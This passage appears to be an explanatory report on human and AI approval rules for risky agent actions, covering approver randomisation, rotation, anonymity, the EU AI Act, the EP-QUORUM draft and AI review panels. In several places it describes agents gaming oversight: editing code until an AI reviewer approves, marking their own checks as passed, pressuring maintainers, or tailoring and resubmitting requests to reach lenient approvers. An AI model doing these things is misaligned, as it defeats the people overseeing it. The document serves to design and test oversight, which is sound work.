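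Copilot may also miss the same mistakes as the author if the same model, or a closely related one, wrote the code. An author can request a new review from Copilot after every commit, so an agent could keep making small edits until Copilot approves. Copilot would keep reviewing them even after a colleague might have lost patience.

A company can add an AI reviewer without giving up a human one by requiring both reviews. GitHub lets administrators require *status checks*, automated tests that must pass before a change merges, and an AI review could be one of these. The administrator should specify which program may report the result, because otherwise any person or program with write permission, including a coding agent, can mark the check as passed.

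Some risks arise before anyone merges the code. Many repositories automatically run tests and other programs, called workflows, on a proposed change. These workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. By default, a person has to approve each run on Copilot's changes. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* describes a setting that removes this step so that Copilot gets test results sooner. A company that uses it should make sure the workflows can't reach production data, since the later review can't undo what they have done.

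There is little evidence yet on how well people review AI-written code. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approved more of it over time, but could not tell whether this was because the code had improved or because the reviewers had become less careful.

### What Amazon changed in 2026

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, after a series of failures on its shopping website. The report relied on an internal email from Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the site's technology. Amazon denied in a statement that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) sets out both accounts.

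Other reports suggest that Amazon did tighten review, but for its most important systems rather than for AI-assisted code alone. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems in which engineers needed two reviews before deploying a change. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a note in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. A two-review rule for everyone who works on those systems would be consistent with Amazon's denial.

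Amazon has confirmed that it introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems after an interruption at its cloud business. The Financial Times linked the interruption to Kiro, an AI coding tool. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, which it said could happen with any developer tool.

A rule that applies only to AI-written code would not have covered the one website failure that Amazon linked to AI. By its account, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, and none of the failures involved AI-written code. A second reviewer would have helped only by knowing the advice was wrong or checking another source. It makes more sense to set the number of reviewers by how much damage a change could do, which a company can judge more easily than how much an AI contributed.

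Requiring senior approval could also create a bottleneck. Reviewers at Lucent generally covered no more than 300 lines in a session of up to two hours. An agent can write 3,000 lines of code in a day, which would take a senior engineer 20 hours to read at that pace. The engineer would have to read faster, delay the changes or approve some of them unread. A company that wants senior engineers to read AI-written code carefully therefore has to limit how much of it they are sent.

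## Assigning approvers at random, rotating them and hiding identities

Code authors usually pick their own reviewers. A company can prevent this by having its approval system pick an approver at random for each request. The requester then faces the average approver instead of the most lenient one, as long as no one else can approve a request after one approver has refused it. In the earlier example, with four strict engineers and one lenient one, random assignment cut the share of bad requests approved from 50% to 10.8%.

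A random draw can also make a quorum harder to defeat. The table compares an ordinary two-of-five quorum with a rule under which the system randomly draws two of the five engineers and both must agree. In the first two rows, the lenient engineer passes 50% of bad requests and 99% of good ones, while the strict engineers pass 1% of bad requests and 80% of good ones. In the last row, two of the five approve every request and the other three pass 1% of bad requests.

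| | Any two of five | Two drawn at random, both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests that pass, one lenient engineer | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Good requests that pass, one lenient engineer | 99.8% | 70% |
| Bad requests that pass, two who always say yes | 100% | 10.6% |

The draw blocks far more bad requests but also refuses 30% of good ones, because only two people vote and either can stop the action. The rule therefore suits actions where approving a bad request is much worse than refusing a good one.

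Random assignment also changes the effect of hiring more approvers. If two of 50 engineers are corrupt, they can pass any request under a rule that accepts any two approvals. If the system instead draws two approvers at random for each request, it picks both corrupt engineers only once in 1,225 requests on average.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested assigning auditors to factories at random in the Indian state of Gujarat, along with changes to auditors' pay and spot checks on their work. Since 1996, many of the state's most polluting factories have had to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator.

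Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so a lenient auditor could expect more business. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were presumably reporting measurements they had not taken.

The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The old system continued at 240 of them. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

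The old system produced very unreliable reports. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in their smoke, but 59% of the colleges' readings at such plants were over the limit. Auditors also reported that 73% of plants were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the result. Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the new system still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, while 14% of the colleges' readings fell in that range.

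Factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the smaller fall in air pollution could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The estimate depends partly on extreme readings from a few plants in the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

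The experiment can't show how much of this came from random assignment, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package. They argue that the changes depend on each other, because a factory could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody checked the readings, and spot checks would do less if auditors still gained business by being known as lenient. Paying auditors for accuracy probably helped too, since the pollution they reported jumped when the payments began, but the researchers did not randomise that change.

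Before the experiment, Gujarat had a rotation rule that let an audit firm serve the same factory for at most three years in a row. The rule did not keep reports honest, perhaps because the factory could replace one lenient auditor with another.

More frequent government inspections did not make up for poor incentives either. The same team's report *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) describes a second experiment that roughly doubled inspections, from two to four a year. In a preliminary analysis, the extra inspections did not significantly reduce pollution. The team suggests they had little effect because any penalty was still several steps away.

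An AI agent does not pay the engineers who approve its requests, but those engineers may report to the manager who wants the agent's task finished. A company could copy more of the Gujarat package by having someone outside that manager's team assess the approvers and recheck a random fifth of their decisions. This would mainly deter engineers from approving requests they know are bad. The Gujarat auditors often reported numbers that honest measurement would have contradicted, so the experiment is weaker evidence about engineers who honestly misjudge a difficult request.

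### Rotation and its costs

*Rotation* means reassigning approvers to different requesters at set intervals. An approver who works with the same requester for years may stop checking carefully, or the two may agree to cheat. A new approver has no past decisions to defend and may notice what the previous one missed or hid. But the newcomer knows less about the work, and may refuse good requests or miss problems that an experienced approver would recognise.

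Rotation is most useful against wrongdoing that needs repeated approvals. Suppose a fraud needs one approval a month for six months, and one of five engineers is corrupt. If that engineer is the permanent approver, the fraud always gets through. If the company draws an approver at random each month and the honest engineers each pass 10% of bad requests, the chance of approval is 28% in any month and 0.05% for all six months. A fixed rota gives much less protection against a single act, such as deleting a database, because the corrupt engineer can wait for their turn.

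The United States requires the partners who lead and review audits of listed companies to rotate. An audit firm puts one partner in charge of each client, and a second partner checks the work. Under rules adopted after the collapse of the energy company Enron, both must leave after five consecutive years and stay away for another five. The client may keep the same audit firm, so its files and junior staff can provide some continuity.

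In *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017) used confidential data from the US audit regulator on 3,333 clients of six large firms from 2008 to 2014. On average, they found no evidence that audits got worse during a partner's term and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved them, though companies did announce more corrections to past accounts in the two years after a rotation.

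After a rotation, audit hours rose in the new partner's first year and then declined, while fees fell at first and later recovered. For large and complex clients, the incoming partner often seems to have shadowed the outgoing one before the handover. The published version of the study, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, concludes that firms make costly efforts to limit disruption and audit failures.

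These results don't show that rotation is useless. The rule removes every partner after five years, so the data can't show how audits would look after ten. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be short enough to prevent a serious decline.

Studies from China, which also has a five-year limit, are more favourable to rotation. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, studied the adjustments that auditors made to companies' accounts and found better audits in the years just before and after a mandatory change of partner. Supporters of rotation argue that it works partly as peer review, because a partner who expects a successor to read the files has a reason to leave them in good order.

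The benefit of rotation may depend on what other safeguards exist. Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, studied 273 listed Chinese companies and found better audits in the three years after a rotation. Audits improved most in provinces with less developed legal systems and less concentrated audit markets, and they found no improvement where legal conventions were more developed. This could help explain the American result, since US auditors already face inspections and a high risk of lawsuits.

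When approvers rotate, the successor can be someone who has worked with the outgoing approver. CUHK Business School's *Does Guanxi Among Auditors Defeat the Purpose of Auditor Rotation?* summarises a study of 4,257 pairs of outgoing and incoming auditors in China. Audit firms preferred successors who had worked with the outgoing partner, which made it easier to pass on knowledge about the client. The researchers found no evidence that quality suffered, and these successors were more likely to warn of problems in their opinions. A company worried mainly about honest mistakes can therefore allow a long handover. One that fears collusion has more reason to pick the successor at random, because a corrupt approver would want a friend to take over.

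Changing the whole audit firm brings in people with fewer ties to earlier decisions. *Data Points*, from the US audit regulator PCAOB, reports that an average of 29% of companies with serious corrections to their accounts had changed audit firms in the year before announcing them, compared with about 11% of companies in general each year. New auditors may have found errors that the old ones missed, but companies with accounting problems may also be more likely to change auditors.

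### Why bank staff must take leave

Mandatory leave is a temporary form of rotation. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) tells banks to keep employees in sensitive jobs away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks a year. The stated reason is that most frauds and embezzlements "require the continual presence of the wrongdoer".

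For example, a clerk might steal one customer's deposit and cover the gap with the next customer's money. The clerk then has to cover each new gap the same way for as long as the fraud lasts. If the clerk is away for two weeks, a customer may complain about a missing deposit and reach a colleague who looks into it.

Leave exposes the fraud only if the clerk loses control of the work and someone else does it, because otherwise nobody will see the gap. The Federal Reserve therefore says that employees on leave should not carry out their duties, even electronically, that another employee should process their daily work, and that the absence should last long enough for all pending transactions to clear.

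A company can apply the same rule to engineers who approve an agent's actions. While an engineer is away, the company should suspend their approval rights and send their requests and alerts to someone else. It should also look for scripts the engineer left running, because a script can keep hiding a problem while the engineer is on holiday.

The evidence for mandatory leave is weaker than the reasoning behind it. The fraud examiners' survey links leave and job rotation to smaller losses, but these comparisons have the same flaws as the comparison for management review. Leave also does not stop a theft that takes twenty minutes.

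### Hiding who asks and who decides

A company can hide the requester's identity from the approver, the approver's identity from the requester, or both. Approvers who don't know who is asking can't defer to a senior colleague or favour a friend. Hiding the approver's identity prevents requesters from putting pressure on that person or writing a justification tailored to them. Scientific journals commonly hide reviewers' names from authors.

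Hiding the approver's identity seems especially useful when an AI agent makes the request. If the agent in the UK AI Security Institute's incident had not known which of many maintainers would decide on its code, it would have had to pressure all of them, and someone would have been more likely to report it.

Google has tested hiding the requester's identity, in this case the name of a code change's author. *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review* (Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2019 experiment in which 300 engineers carried out 5,217 reviews with a browser extension that removed the author's name. Another 95 engineers, randomly assigned to a comparison group, reviewed changes with names visible. All were volunteers, and authors could still see who was reviewing their code.

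Reviewers often knew the author anyway. Authors at Google normally choose their own reviewers, mostly from their own team. In these ordinary reviews, reviewers named the author correctly 77% of the time, were unsure 21% of the time and guessed wrong 2%. The most common clues were the part of the code being changed and the type of change. Authors also revealed their identity by contacting the reviewer, for example to ask for a quick decision.

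Reviewers found it much harder to guess who wrote the code when Google chose them at random. Google does this for *readability* reviews, which check whether code follows the company's style and recommended practices for a programming language. It draws the reviewers from a queue of certified engineers, which has hundreds of members for popular languages. These reviewers identified the author 5% of the time and were unsure the other 95%. Random assignment makes hiding identities practical because a randomly chosen reviewer seldom knows the author or the project.

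Hiding names did not measurably slow the reviews. Reviewers in both groups spent longer on each change, on average, during the experiment than before it, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. However, 36% of the engineers who had reviewed without names said after the study that it had slowed them down, while 59% noticed no effect.

Quality did not fall either, as engineers were no more likely to reverse a change later if the reviewer had not seen the author's name. When Murphy-Hill and colleagues asked about the main benefit of hiding names, a third of the 198 people who answered said they had reviewed more thoroughly because they could not rely on the author's reputation. Slightly more than a third saw no benefit, often because they had guessed who the author was.

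The effect on fairness is less clear. Although 31% of the reviewers thought they had been fairer, people whose ordinary changes were reviewed anonymously without their knowledge noticed no difference. The experiment did not test whether reviewers became less biased or caught more malicious changes. It therefore supports hiding names as workable but does not show that doing so makes approvals safer.

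### When an approver needs a name

The requester's identity is sometimes part of the request. In one Google review, an author had added themselves to the list of people who could approve changes to some code. The extension that hid the author's name also hid it in the list, so the reviewer could not tell who would gain the right to approve changes.

Google's extension had a button that revealed the author. Reviewers used it in 47 of about 5,160 reviews, or 0.9%, yet 52% of participants called such an option essential. Reviewers used it to check permissions, get background information or contact the author. An approval system should have a similar button and record who pressed it and why.

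A requester's track record can also be useful evidence. Suppose 1% of one agent's requests are bad, compared with 20% of another's, and a false approval is 100 times as harmful as a false refusal. If each engineer approves 90% of good requests and 10% of bad ones, one approval is enough to accept a request from the first agent, but a request from the second needs two independent approvals. Engineers who don't know which agent is asking can't tell which requests need the second approval.

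But the approval system can use the track record without showing the engineers a name. It records which agent sent each request, so it can require two approvals for requests from the less reliable agent. It can also show engineers relevant facts, such as whether the requester has permission to work on that database. Google's engineers wanted a similar compromise. Most supported showing the author's time zone and whether the author was on the reviewer's team, but more thought showing the author's seniority was unwise than thought it worthwhile.

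Hiding names can also make conversation harder. Of the 233 people at Google who described the main drawback of hiding names, nearly half mentioned missing background information, such as why the author wanted the change or how urgent it was, and 21% mentioned barriers to talking outside the review tool. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest anonymous messaging, which would also keep a record of the discussion. If an agent seeking approval for a risky action can contact an engineer only through the approval system, others can later see what it told the engineer.

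### Small teams, missing expertise and accountability

Identities are hard to hide in a small company. If its five engineers share an office and only one of them runs the clean-up agent, everyone will know where a deletion request came from. Hiding the approver is also of limited use, because a determined requester can contact all five candidates. The company can still choose the approver at random, which works even when everyone knows each other.

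Randomly chosen approvers may lack the expertise to judge a request. Suppose two of the five engineers are database experts who approve 5% of bad deletions, and the other three approve 30%. Choosing at random from all five lets 20% of bad deletions through, compared with 5% when choosing only from the experts. But with only two experts, the requester can easily guess who will decide, and the experts may be too busy to answer quickly.

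Choosing expert reviewers can also make it harder to hide the author's identity. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite research at Microsoft in which reviewers gave more useful comments when they had worked with the code before. Those reviewers are probably the most likely to recognise the author. Google partly avoids this conflict by separating two questions. A random certified reviewer can judge whether the code follows the rules for its language, but if the author does not own the code, an owner must also approve the change. Similarly, a company could have a database expert judge whether a deletion is safe, and an engineer drawn at random from a larger pool check that the command matches the request and that the backup works.

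A further objection is that hidden approvers are harder to hold responsible. An engineer may take less care if nobody will learn who approved a disastrous deletion. A requester also can't point out that the approver has a personal interest in the outcome. These problems are serious if the company never records the name, but much less so if it hides the name only until the decision.

### A random draw with names revealed afterwards

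Google's readability queue is close to a workable compromise because it draws reviewers at random from a pool of qualified people. Murphy-Hill and colleagues recommend revealing the author's name once the reviewer has approved the change, partly so that engineers stay familiar with their colleagues' work. They did not test revealing the name at that point, and their experiment did not hide the reviewer's identity, so their evidence does not cover the full combination below.

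For the database deletion, the company would list the engineers qualified to judge it, leaving out anyone who set the agent its task. The agent would submit its final request before the system drew an approver from the list. If the agent saw the draw first, it could tailor the request to that approver or wait for a more favorable one. A request that the agent withdraws and sends again should go back to the same engineer, because otherwise the agent could get a new approver by withdrawing it.

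The engineer would see the facts of the request but not the name of the person behind it, and could reveal that name if necessary. After the decision, the system would show both names to the people responsible for the database and keep them in a log. The agent doesn't need to learn who decided. Over hundreds of requests, it could use that information to work out which engineers are lenient and how to persuade them.

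The company also has to protect the draw, because anyone who controls it can choose the approver. The log makes tampering easier to spot. If five engineers share 200 requests at random, each should get about 40, and chance will rarely give anyone more than 55. If one engineer has decided 80, the company should investigate both that engineer and the system that made the draws.

Unanswered requests can distort the draw even if nobody tampers with it. Suppose the system draws again whenever an engineer fails to answer in time. If the lenient engineer always answers and the four strict ones answer only half the time, the lenient engineer decides a third of the requests instead of a fifth. The share of bad requests approved then rises from 10.8% to 17.3%. The company can prevent this by drawing only from engineers who are on duty and giving them enough time to review each request.

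## Approval rules written for AI systems

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act sets a two-person rule for AI systems that identify people from a distance, for example by matching a face on CCTV to a database. At least two people must confirm the match before the organisation using the system acts on it. The rule does not apply yet.

### The EU's rule for biometric identification

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify the match. The rule covers only remote biometric identification. The Act's definition, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 17*, covers systems meant to identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. The European Commission includes searching pictures from the internet for a face from CCTV, but not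 using a camera at a stadium entrance to look for banned visitors, because visitors have to step in front of it.

The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these areas can put someone in custody, as happened to Brandon Mayfield, so the exception may remove the second check where a mistake does the most harm.

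*Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, limits the burden of this requirement. The two people may work for the same organisation, one of them may be the person operating the system, and it can be enough for the system to log each verification automatically. Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to hide the first person's answer from the second. The FBI examiners who confirmed the Mayfield match also compared the prints themselves, but they knew what the first examiner had concluded.

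Article 14 also does not limit how many people an organisation may ask or specify what happens if one of them rejects the match. An organisation could therefore ask five people and act once any two confirm, which would probably let through more false matches than requiring two named people to agree.

The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment published on EUR-Lex moved the date to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

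### EP-QUORUM, a proposed protocol for agents

The EU's rule specifies who must agree but not how a computer should check that they did. *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a way to check this for requests from AI agents. It is an internet draft, a working document that Iman Schrock of the company EMILIA Protocol submitted individually to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft is not a standard, and this version expires in March 2027.

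For the database deletion, the company first writes a policy that specifies the eligible approvers and their roles, how many must agree, whether their signatures must follow a set order, and how much time they have. The program that carries out deletions gets this policy from a trusted source. It must not rely on a copy sent with the approvals, because an agent could then supply its own policy.

When the agent makes a request, software computes a *hash* of it, a short code that changes if any detail of the request changes. Each approver proves who they are, for example with a fingerprint, and then signs the hash with a key on their own device. The signature is valid only for that exact request, so an agent that gets approval to delete a test copy can't use it to delete the live database.

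Before acting, the program checks that every signature is valid and that all of them cover the same action. It also checks that each approver is on the list and did not make the request, that no approver appears twice, and that no two approvals come from the same key. If any check fails or any required approval is missing, the program does not act. The company still has to decide who counts as the requester. If it names only the agent, the engineer who gave the agent its task could supply one of the approvals.

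The policy can use either of two modes. In threshold mode, approval from any k people on the list is enough. In ordered mode, approvers must sign in the order of the list. A policy that requires two approvals from a list of five could be described as "two of five" in either mode, but in ordered mode the first two people must both approve, and the other three can't replace them. If the approvers are engineers who each approve 10% of bad requests and 90% of good ones, threshold mode passes 8.1% of bad requests and 99.95% of good ones, while ordered mode passes 1% and 81%.

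Earlier versions of the draft did not prove the order of signing, because someone could prepare all the approvals in advance and have people sign them in reverse. The current version can require each approver after the first to sign a hash of the previous approver's completed approval, including the signature. This shows that the earlier signature existed, but not that the later approver looked at it.

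By default, all signatures must come within 15 minutes of the first. A limit like this would have made it harder for the attackers at Drift to collect approvals over weeks, as they did. But the program checks the times stated in the approvals, which someone could backdate, so it also needs its own clock and expiry date.

EP-QUORUM can prove whose keys signed a request but not that the signers understood it. Signers who read a false description on an altered screen, as Bybit's did, would still produce valid approvals. Schrock acknowledges this, and also that the protocol can't stop approvers from colluding or one person from enrolling under several identities. The protocol does leave a signed record of who approved, which may deter some people from doing either.

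Schrock recommends that when a high-value action needs approvals in a set order, each approver should see the earlier decisions, partly because a malicious system could show different people different versions of the request. But seeing earlier decisions makes approvers more likely to copy them. It would be safer for software to compare what each approver saw, and to reveal the decisions only after everyone has answered.

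An approver can also sign a refusal, which can never become an approval. But a refusal, like an approval, covers one exact action, so an agent could change a detail and ask again. A company that used EP-QUORUM would still need a shared record of refusals that covers the outcome and not just the command.

### What agent products and guidance offer

Most agent products ask only the user to approve actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 products available in April 2026. Fifteen asked the user to approve actions while the agent worked, and 16 let users set limits in advance, such as which folders the agent could use.

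Wang and colleagues argue that so many companies chose human approval because it is more reliable than an AI's judgment. But they counted the companies that offer it, which doesn't measure how well it works, and later in 2026 Anthropic made an AI classifier the default in Claude Code for many customers. Their stronger argument is that a model may lack information it needs. Even a perfect model can't tell from a command whether the company retired a database last week if nobody recorded that where the model can read it.

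The user who approves an action is usually the person who set the task, so the approval doesn't bring in a second person. Technical standards make it hard to involve colleagues. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) explains that the main standards for letting software act on someone's behalf were designed for individual users, and that no popular protocol supported an agent shared by a team whose members have different permissions.

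Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises customers to match the level of approval to the risk. Under its *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, an agent may read data without approval, and a low-risk change needs one reviewer. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, but the customer decides whether that means one reviewer or several. If nobody answers in time, the system can ask other reviewers, alert management or apply a safe default, usually blocking the action.

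AWS has a separate multi-party approval feature, in which a set number of team members must approve protected operations, such as sharing a backup vault with another account.

Singapore's government framework for AI agents recommends human approval at defined points instead of at every step. These points include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent and limits set by the user. Some guidance adds that a company can relax these requirements as an agent proves reliable, but proving reliability takes a long record of good requests. If 1% of an agent's requests are bad, there is a 5% chance that 300 requests in a row will all be good. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence, the company would need about 3,000 good requests. The company also can't learn much about how an agent will handle its first deletion from a record of renaming files.

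AI companies use two-person rules to control their own staff. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that its new security measures included two-party authorization for access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This is meant to stop an employee, or someone with an employee's account, from stealing a model. Such a rule does not govern whether an agent may delete a customer's database. A company that lets agents work through employees' accounts should make sure that an agent can't act as one of the two parties.

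### Matching the rule to the action

A company can combine these ideas by letting automated checks handle routine actions, sending moderately risky ones to a designated approver, and requiring a quorum for the few that could do severe and permanent harm. This greatly reduces the number of reviews. For example, an agent might make 1,000 requests, of which 900 are routine, 90 are moderately risky and ten are irreversible. If three of five engineers had to approve every request, they would do about 3,300 reviews, or 660 each. If only the ten irreversible actions needed the quorum, the total would fall to about 123, or 25 each.

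*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* sorts agents' actions into 12 classes, mainly by how easily someone can undo them. The table lists a suggested approval rule for some of these classes.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Draft an email or report | Yes | Automated check |
| Add a note to an internal record | Yes | Automated check |
| Merge code or close a case | Partly | One designated approver |
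| Send a message to a customer | Rarely | One designated approver |
| Send money | No | One designated approver for small sums, a quorum for large ones |
| Change who has access to a system | No, and it can enable further harm | Quorum |
| Give another agent access rights | It extends what agents can do | Quorum |

Whether an action can be undone is not enough to choose an approval rule. A wrong message to one customer may need only an apology, while the same message to a million customers could be a disaster. Reading data changes nothing but can still expose medical records. A company can undo a deletion only if someone notices it before the last backup expires.

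The agent should not decide which approval rule applies to its own request. AWS advises against relying on any AI model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent, because hidden instructions could cause it to label a dangerous action as low-risk. Fixed rules should determine the final risk label.

Fixed rules based only on a command's wording can also fail, because the same build command can be harmless in one project and delete everything in another. It is safer to base the rule on what the agent's account can access. If that account can't delete production data, the agent can delete it only through a separate program that requires approval from the quorum, whatever command the agent writes.

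Several agents can also do together what the company would not let any of them do alone. *Agent Reliability Profiles* gives an example in which one agent retrieves data, a second prepares a transaction and a third submits it. The company should therefore apply its limits to the combined result, just as it should add up payments that someone has split to avoid a second approver.

### Quorums of AI models

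AI models can review requests in seconds, so a company might use them as some or all of the approvers in a quorum. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, tested panels of two, four or seven models, with larger panels for riskier changes. The models had different roles, such as security auditor or backup reviewer. Votes from reviewers with a better record counted for more, and some roles could veto a change. A separate program carried out the change only after checking the panel's signatures.

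He and Yu wrote 500 scenarios in which an agent proposed a change to a company's computer systems. They reported results for 250 safe and 120 unsafe changes, each judged five times.

| Reviewer | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent, checking its own request | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| A panel using different models | 0.3% | 3.1% |

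The panel using one model did no better than an agent checking itself, as we would expect if copies of a model make the same mistakes. But the one-model panel used only a small, fast model, while the mixed panel could also use two of the most capable general models, so some of the improvement may have come from better reviewers rather than from variety. A fairer test would compare the mixed panel with its best member working alone with the same information.

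The scenarios also suited the panel. He and Yu wrote them from templates, with hazards such as deleting the only backup, and one of the panel's roles was to look for problems with backups. When they gave the reviewers generic roles instead, the panel approved 14.8% of unsafe changes and refused 15.1% of safe ones. Real requests will include dangers that no role covers.

Different models can also share some errors, as those in Li and Hai's committees did. In He and Yu's simulation of shared errors, their panel approved 0.8% of unsafe changes when the correlation between the models' errors was 0.5, and 8.4% when the correlation was perfect. Attackers benefit from correlated errors, and one hidden instruction in a log file may mislead every model that reads it.

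Copies of the same model should not hold several seats on an approval panel. Suppose a panel has two engineers and three copies of a model, a request needs three approvals, and the copies always agree. The panel's decision then always matches the model's, whatever the engineers decide, so if the model approves 10% of bad requests, the panel does too. Five independent approvers with the same error rate would pass only 0.86% of bad requests.

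A company can avoid this by treating the AI panel as an additional check. It could require the panel to approve an irreversible action before the request reaches the engineers, and leave the engineers' own quorum unchanged. As with Copilot's approvals on GitHub, the main danger is that an AI's approval replaces a person's. Putting the panel first also gives people fewer requests to review, because they see only those the panel has passed. He and Yu measured typical delays of 1.5 to 4 seconds for their panels, but they assumed the median of 12 minutes for human review.

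### Testing the rule with planted requests

A log entry with two names shows that two people signed off, but not that either would have noticed a mistake. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests for laws like the AI Act, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. An organisation subject to Article 14(5) could use its logs to pass a checklist. An experiment would involve giving the two people false matches and counting how many they both confirmed.

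A company can run the same kind of experiment on its approvers by planting test requests that look like ordinary ones. Some should name the wrong database, some should have a misleading summary, and some should repeat a request that someone has already refused.

Test requests can easily be too obvious. If an automated check runs first, approvers see only the dangerous requests it missed. Anthropic's testers did about three times worse on requests its classifier missed than on requests it blocked, so a company that plants obvious dangers could overestimate its approvers' detection rate threefold. Test requests should also be rare, because people who have just seen several bad requests will look harder for the next one.

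The company should also plant some unusual but legitimate requests, because otherwise an engineer who refuses everything will get a perfect score. It should allow for chance as well. If an engineer refuses 45 of 50 bad test requests, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 78% to 97%. Testing a whole quorum takes even longer. If a quorum stops all 100 bad test requests, it could still be passing as many as 3% of bad requests.

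Refusal rates on real requests are harder to interpret, since a low rate may only mean that the agent makes few bad requests. They are more useful if the company assigns requests to engineers at random. An engineer who then refuses 1% of several hundred requests, while colleagues refuse 8%, is probably more lenient.

Decision times can reveal approvals made too quickly for proper consideration. Schrock recommends recording when an approver first saw a request and when they signed it, and suggests that a company may discount an approval that came almost immediately. A long delay proves less, because the engineer may have left the page open without reading it. If the company sets a minimum time, some people will wait for the button to become active instead of using the time to review the request.

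Under *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, an agent does not qualify as having human approval for every material action if the logs show that people approve by reflex. The company should move it to a more autonomous tier, whatever the software's settings.

### The case against quorums

The most common complaint about quorums is that they are slow. This depends on whom the company has to wait for. Suppose five engineers each take 30 minutes to answer on average, with many quick replies and a few very slow ones, and all of them approve a good request. (The table assumes that their response times are independent and follow an exponential distribution.)

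| Rule | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Any one of five | 6 minutes |
| Two of five | 13.5 minutes |
| Three of five | 23.5 minutes |
| One designated engineer | 30 minutes |
| Two designated engineers, both must agree | 45 minutes |
| All five | 68.5 minutes |

A three-of-five quorum is faster here than one designated engineer because the company doesn't have to wait for the two slowest people, but it interrupts five people instead of one. Quorums are slow when particular people must agree, including when two engineers are drawn at random and both must approve.

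Emergencies are a stronger objection to requiring several approvers, because even a few minutes is too long to wait if an intruder is copying customer data. But most urgent actions stop something, such as disconnecting a server or suspending an account, and the company can usually reverse them, so it can let any one engineer take them while still requiring a quorum to delete data. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but doesn't require two people to press it.

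In a rare emergency that needs an irreversible action, one engineer could override the quorum. The system would alert the others at once, and someone else would review the decision afterwards. The agent should never be able to declare the emergency. Suppose three-of-five approval passes 0.86% of bad requests, but a tenth of bad requests go through an emergency route where one engineer approves 10% of them. The overall rate then doubles to about 1.8%. If requesters can choose the emergency route freely, it rises to 10%, the same as with no quorum.

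A quorum can also blur responsibility. Schrock warns that adding approvers can make things worse if each approves without thinking and nobody feels that their decision matters. The less experienced nurses in the March 2026 simulation did no better in pairs than alone. One solution is to give each approver a different question, as Google does when it separates code style from ownership. But then only one person can catch a mistake on each question, so for the most dangerous actions every approver should answer every question.

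Finally, a quorum may make a company overconfident, leading it to give its agent more power than its approvers can safely supervise. Schrock presents the two-person rule as a way to give an agent real authority without relying on any one person. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, if 5% of bad requests fool everyone, three-of-five approval reduces false approvals from 5 to about 2.6. If the company then lets the agent make twice as many such requests, false approvals will rise back to about 5. The company should test the quorum before giving the agent more authority, and keep protections that work even when every approver is wrong, such as a backup that neither the agent nor its approvers can delete.
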